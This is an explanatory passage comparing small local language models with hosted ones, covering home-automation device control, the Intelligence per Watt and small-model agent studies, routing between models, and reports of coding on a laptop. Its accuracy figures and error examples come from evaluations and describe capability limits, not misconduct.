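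Gemma got all 20 coding cases right in five groups of tasks, which included publishing a message and saving data between runs, but only 20 of the other 30. Many of the harder cases used functions that don't follow the usual Python conventions. For example, a program must call Wactorz's function for following a sensor without "await", which similar functions often need. Gemma failed two of the seven cases that used this function, even though the prompt gave correct and incorrect examples. Local models will probably have similar trouble with other unfamiliar libraries.

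Sonnet, a hosted model, scored lower than Gemma at planning, mainly because it declined only one of the five rules that the building's devices couldn't support.

### Doing too much and doing nothing

Of the 116 device-control requests, 39 were impossible because the building didn't have the requested device. Although the prompt included a warning that acting on the wrong device is far worse than doing nothing, Gemma 4 E2B issued a command for 34 of the impossible requests and Qwen3.5-2B for 26.

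Qwen3.5-4B had the opposite problem, returning an empty list for 56 of the 77 requests it should have carried out, although it was right in 20 of the 21 cases where it did act. Qwen3.5-0.8B returned an empty list every time, so it controlled no devices but got every impossible request right and scored 34%.

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between ignoring a command and carrying out the wrong one. Qwen3.5-2B scored higher than the 4B model, but for a front door, most people would rather have a model that sometimes ignores a command than one that unlocks the door when they ask for something else, though they might prefer the 2B model for a bedside lamp.

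Constrained decoding would not have prevented most of the unwanted actions. Of the 70 commands that models issued for impossible requests, 53 named a device that was in the building. The models had substituted another device for the missing one, and restricting their output to a list of valid names doesn't prevent that.

Larger local models mostly avoided both problems. Gemma 4 26B A4B correctly did nothing for at least 38 of the 39 impossible requests. But it averaged 10 seconds per device command, and the 12B model averaged 14, compared with 3 for Sonnet. Most of the delay probably comes from processing the device list, since the sorting calls took under half a second. The prompt with the list averaged over 20,000 tokens, so it wouldn't fit in LM Studio's default context.

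### The live test

Kasnesis and colleagues then sent 46 requests to the running system in one of the two buildings. For each request, one person judged whether the right thing happened, nothing else changed and the reply was true.

| Set-up | Direct commands (26) | Rules and schedules (20) | Cost of hosted calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls hosted | 25 | 15 | $2.47 |
| Planning and code hosted, the rest local | 24 | 15 | $0.70 |
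| All calls local | 24 | 12 | $0 |

Local models came within one case of Sonnet on direct commands, as expected from the offline test. Running everything locally led to three fewer successes on rules and schedules. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it is consistent with the local models' weakness in code.

The live test also revealed failures that the offline test had missed. The fully hosted set-up treated "in two minutes turn off the livingroom lights" as conversation and did nothing. When someone asked it to turn on the living-room lights whenever the door opened, it switched on every light in the house, while the set-ups with local models replied that there was no door sensor. Two requests failed because a fault in Wactorz made correct programs keep reading zero. Several requests needed no new code because Wactorz handled them with ready-made programs.

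This system shows that a model small enough for a home graphics card can control real devices with few mistakes, but results from one system can't establish what failure rate other households should expect. Even in this building, 24 successes in 26 commands are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 75% to 99%. The person judging also knew which set-up was running, the researchers wrote the answer key, and another home would have different devices and names for them.

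### Half a million ChatGPT prompts

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested models on a much wider range of requests than a home assistant receives. They used 500,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and removed duplicates, unintelligible prompts, very long ones and any not in English. They added 500,000 questions from NaturalReasoning, a research collection focused on science and mathematics, and about 38,500 exam-style questions. The models answered each one in a single reply, without tools.

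For the chat prompts, which often have no single right answer, a language model compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. A reply that won or tied counted as a success. The paper names GPT-4o as the judge in one place and Qwen3-235B in another. If Qwen3-235B was the judge, it was comparing other models' answers with its own.

The headline result is that local models could handle 88.7% of all the queries. A query counted if at least one of more than 20 local models got it right, so matching that figure in practice would require always knowing in advance which model to ask. For example, if three models each answered 60% of questions correctly, and their errors were independent, at least one would be right 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% of the time. Models were also classed as local by their active parameters rather than their total, so the group included gpt-oss-120B, which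 needs far more memory than an ordinary graphics card has.

Results for individual models are more relevant to someone who runs only one:

| Model | Chat prompts: win or tie | NaturalReasoning: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.2% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.9% | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 77.3% | 67.3% |
| *Comparison:* gpt-oss-120B | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| *Frontier:* GPT-5 | 81.9% | 82.9% |
| *Frontier:* Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% | 76.9% |
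| *Frontier:* Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.5% | 77.9% |

On chat, gpt-oss-20B was less than 5 points behind GPT-5. GPT-5 itself lost to the reference answer 18% of the time, so a losing reply can still be useful. A tie doesn't guarantee a correct reply, because both answers may contain the same false date. The gaps were larger on NaturalReasoning, where answers had to match a known solution. Architecture and engineering questions were especially hard, and about 59% of them were not solved by any local model.

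Nearly half the chat prompts concerned arts, entertainment and media, so a high score partly reflects how well a model writes stories. The study doesn't report results for summarising or translation separately, and it is weak evidence about translation in particular because it included no non-English prompts.

The researchers also ran Qwen3-4B on an iPhone 16 Pro. With 4-bit parameters, each answer took 37 seconds on average, and 38% were correct. On a Mac with an M4 Max chip, answers took 3.5 seconds and 44.5% were correct. Four-bit precision and a small model therefore make it possible to get private answers on a phone, though slowly.

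In May 2026, Saad-Falcon and Narayan, in *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, described chat and simple retrieval as nearly saturated on local models, but said hosted models still did better on tasks that involve coding or using a web browser. They repeated the 88.7% figure and gave no new measurement of chat.

Replacing the hosted model in an existing assistant is harder. In the OpenJarvis project, Saad-Falcon and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B in two popular assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell by 25 to 39 points on two sets of tasks. Automatically improving the prompts recovered only about 5 points. Having a frontier model also revise the tool descriptions, settings and other parts of the set-up recovered 13 to 32 points. The frontier model was needed only during this tuning, and the finished assistant ran entirely on the user's own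 hardware.

### Are most calls easy enough?

An agent often calls a model many times for one task, and many of these calls are simple. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue that small models should therefore handle most of the calls. They define small models as those that fit on a consumer device, which in 2025 mostly meant models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

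Their main argument is that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a large model can do, such as turning an email into a calendar entry. Software has to read the result, so following one format consistently matters more than versatility. A 7-billion-parameter model also costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. The agent's own records can provide examples for specialised fine-tuning.

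Belcak and colleagues propose that developers gradually convert agents to small models by recording an agent's calls, removing private data, grouping similar calls, and fine-tuning a small model for each group. They estimate that small models could reliably take over about 60% of calls in MetaGPT, an agent that imitates a software company; 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They based these estimates on reading how the agents work and didn't run any replacement models. Belcak said in a talk, recorded in Arize's *NVIDIA’s Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future*, that the paper is a position piece and doesn't introduce a new benchmark.

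Nvidia, where the team works, also has a commercial interest in the idea because it promotes its own models and software for building such systems. But others have reached similar conclusions. The 2025 survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* recommends using small models by default and larger ones for the hardest cases.

The home-automation results partly support the argument. Without fine-tuning for Wactorz, Gemma 4 26B A4B was close to the hosted models on four of the five kinds of call. But it has more than twice as many parameters as the models Belcak and colleagues had in mind, and the models with 4 billion parameters or fewer were unreliable at device control and planning.

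An agent can fail many tasks even when most of its calls are easy. Suppose a task takes 20 calls, 19 of them easy, and a small model gets each easy call right 99% of the time and the hard one 50% of the time. It then completes the whole task 0.99¹⁹ × 0.5 = 41% of the time. If a larger model handles the hard call and gets it right 95% of the time, success rises to 78%. Belcak and colleagues accept that some calls need a large model and recommend combining the two, but their estimates don't measure how often those calls would decide whether a task succeeds.

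**Detecting failure.** A developer who replaces a large model with a small one must find out which answers got worse. This is easy for code with good tests, but much harder for a summary that omits one important condition. Checking samples by hand takes time, and checking every answer with a large model uses up some of the savings. The conversion plan includes periodic retraining but no method for catching individual wrong answers, and the need to catch them could make the approach much more expensive than the price per token suggests.

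Every specialised model needs training data, tests and new versions when the software around it changes. Belcak and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000 examples for fine-tuning. A household that makes 30 requests a day would need almost a year to collect 10,000, and they would be spread over several kinds of call.

Using several models without fine-tuning adds complexity too, sometimes for little gain. In the Wactorz test, using the best local model for each kind of call would have scored 91.8%, compared with 90.7% for Gemma 4 26B A4B alone. The difference is three correct answers out of 280, and it is probably inflated because the best models were picked using the same test cases. The combination also needs at least two models, Gemma 4 26B A4B and Gemma 4 12B. Their 4-bit versions together take up about 21 GB, which leaves little room for context on a 24 GB graphics card. Wang (2026), in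 *Rethinking Scale*, found that for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, a single agent with tools offered the best balance of performance and cost, while teams of agents added overhead for limited gains.

Belcak and colleagues treat the cost of running many small models as an open question. A data centre can process requests from many users together. On one Nvidia data-centre chip, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that handling 64 requests at once gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as handling them one at a time, but a home computer with one user rarely has that many requests to handle at once.

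Belcak and colleagues invited criticism and promised to publish it. NVIDIA's page for this contains a single, friendly exchange from July 2025 and a note about a backlog. The correspondent, Alexei Novikov, adds that many banks and other companies can't legally send confidential data to an outside model. For them, a local model may be worthwhile even if it is less accurate.

### Passing hard cases to a larger model

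Routing means deciding for each request whether the local model or a larger one should answer. In its simplest form, a small classifier decides before either model starts. Alternatively, the local model answers first, and the harness sends the request to the larger model if the answer fails a check.

Suppose a local model can answer 80 of 100 requests correctly. A hosted model gets the same 80 right, plus 15 of the 20 hard ones, and charges one cent per request. The router correctly passes on 16 of the hard requests, but it also passes on 16 easy ones for no benefit. The results are:

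- 64 easy requests stay local, and all 64 answers are right
- 16 easy requests go to the hosted model, and all 16 answers are right
- 16 hard requests go to the hosted model, and 12 answers are right
- 4 hard requests stay local, and all 4 answers are wrong.

| Set-up | Right answers out of 100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Local model only | 80 | 0 cents |
| 32 requests passed on at random | about 85 | 32 cents |
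| Router | 92 | 32 cents |
| Hosted model only | 95 | 100 cents |

The router recovers most of the difference for a third of the price. But if it identified only half of the hard requests, right answers would fall to between 87 and 88, and 10 of the 74 local answers would be wrong. The user would get no warning about those 10, because the router would have marked the requests as easy.

*Intelligence per Watt* simulates dividing 80.2 million queries between four small models and Qwen3-235B, and finds that a router with 80% accuracy would cut costs by 59% without lowering quality. The simulation assumes that any query the router misjudges ends up with the large model, but a real system would first have to detect the mistake.

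The model's stated confidence is a poor signal, as the earlier search and reasoning tests showed. Refusals, failed format checks and runtime errors are more useful, but they don't catch plausible wrong answers. Trying the local model first can also be slow. If it takes 10 seconds to produce a device command that fails the check, and the hosted model then takes 3, the user waits 13 seconds instead of 3. Each request to a hosted model also sends the contents of that request outside the home.

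Kasnesis and colleagues used a fixed setting instead of a classifier to assign a model to each kind of call. This is possible because the kind of call, such as controlling a device or writing code, is always known in advance in Wactorz. Sending only planning and code to Sonnet gave an offline score of 93.9%, compared with 95.4% when Sonnet did everything, and cut the cost by 82%. The savings were so large because device control, which local models did well, accounted for 81% of the all-Sonnet cost owing to its long device list. A fixed setting can't adjust for an unusually hard device command, so this method works best when difficulty depends mostly on the kind of call.

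**Planning remotely and reading locally.** A large model can also do the planning without seeing any private data. *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?* (Radovič, Canini and Pejović, 2026) describes a system in which a larger model receives only the user's request and writes a program for it. The program runs on the user's device and calls a small local model whenever it needs to interpret text. For example, the small model might find the delivery date in an email or identify which of five messages is a complaint. If the text doesn't contain the answer, the small model has to report that.

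Small models did well at extraction and classification when the answer had to be a yes or no, a choice from a list, a number or a short text. On these tasks, Qwen3.5-2B gave exactly the same answer as the 9B model in 91.6% of calls. When the 9B model was run twice on the same question, its answers matched 97.0% of the time, and another language model judged about 95% of the 9B model's answers correct. A model with 0.8 billion parameters agreed with the 9B model markedly less often.

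The approach was much less effective for whole tasks. On simulated phone apps, with Qwen3.6-27B writing the programs, adding the 2B model to read the data raised the success rate from 45.8% to 61.3%. When Qwen3.6-27B read the data itself and worked step by step, it reached 81.0%. At 4 bits, Qwen3.6-27B fits on a 24 GB graphics card, so someone with one would probably do better to have that model handle the whole task. Dividing the work makes more sense on a phone, which can't run the 27B model, since models with fewer than 2 billion parameters solved no tasks alone.

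Dividing the work can also help with long documents. Saad-Falcon and Narayan describe MinionS, an older system in which a hosted model breaks a question into small jobs, a local model does them on short pieces of the document, and the hosted model combines the results. It achieved 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy at less than a fifth of the cost. A local model is therefore likely to do better with several narrow questions about separate sections than with one complicated question about the whole document.

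### Coding on a laptop

People who use local models often describe their hardware and waiting times in more detail than research papers do. *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development* (Migdał, 2026), a blog post for the software company Quesma, describes running the model on a MacBook with an M5 Max chip and 128 GB of memory, using the open-source programming agent OpenCode as the harness. From a single prompt, the model built a working Minesweeper with hexagonal cells and packaged it as instructed. It also built a working web page for a candle shop in a few minutes. Migdał called the page unremarkable by the standards of current frontier models but good enough to be practical.

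Migdał also compared speeds, using 8-bit versions of two models:

| Model | Tokens per second | With drafting | Memory used, with drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18 | 32 | 42 GB |
| *Comparison:* Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93 | 105 | 45 GB |

At 32 tokens per second, 5,000 tokens of code and reasoning take about two and a half minutes. The mixture-of-experts model was three times as fast, but on the Minesweeper task it put everything into one file instead of creating a package as instructed. Migdał recommends the slower model as more powerful, but one run of one task isn't enough to tell which model follows instructions better.

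The memory figures include space for 65,536 tokens of context. A smaller version can run on a graphics card. Migdał quotes a Hacker News user who ran a roughly 6-bit version on an RTX 5090 at 50 tokens per second, with 123,000 tokens of context in about 28 GB. The laptop became too hot for Migdał to keep comfortably on his lap.

Such accounts are good evidence that a task is possible on particular hardware, but not of how often the model succeeds at it. People are more likely to write about a surprising success than about failed attempts. Suppose 1,000 people try a model on a task that it completes 30% of the time. If 10% of the 300 who succeed write about it, and 2% of the 700 who fail do, there will be 30 positive posts and 14 negative ones. About two-thirds of the posts will be positive, even though the model failed 70% of the time.

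Enthusiasm also affects which details people report. Migdał had been disappointed by earlier local models and was "in awe" of this one, so a working candle-shop page may have impressed him more than it would have from a hosted model. An enthusiast may also fix a wrong parser, repeat a failed prompt or wait a long time for a result without mentioning it. Willison measured 21 minutes for Qwen3.8-27B to draw a pelican, which a reader would not guess from the finished drawing.

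Migdał's two coding examples are small programs written from scratch, and they are easy to check by clicking on them. Maintaining an existing program is harder, because a change can work as intended and still break something elsewhere. The low FrontierCode score of the newer and slightly larger Qwen4-35B-A3B suggests that small models are much less ready for maintenance work.
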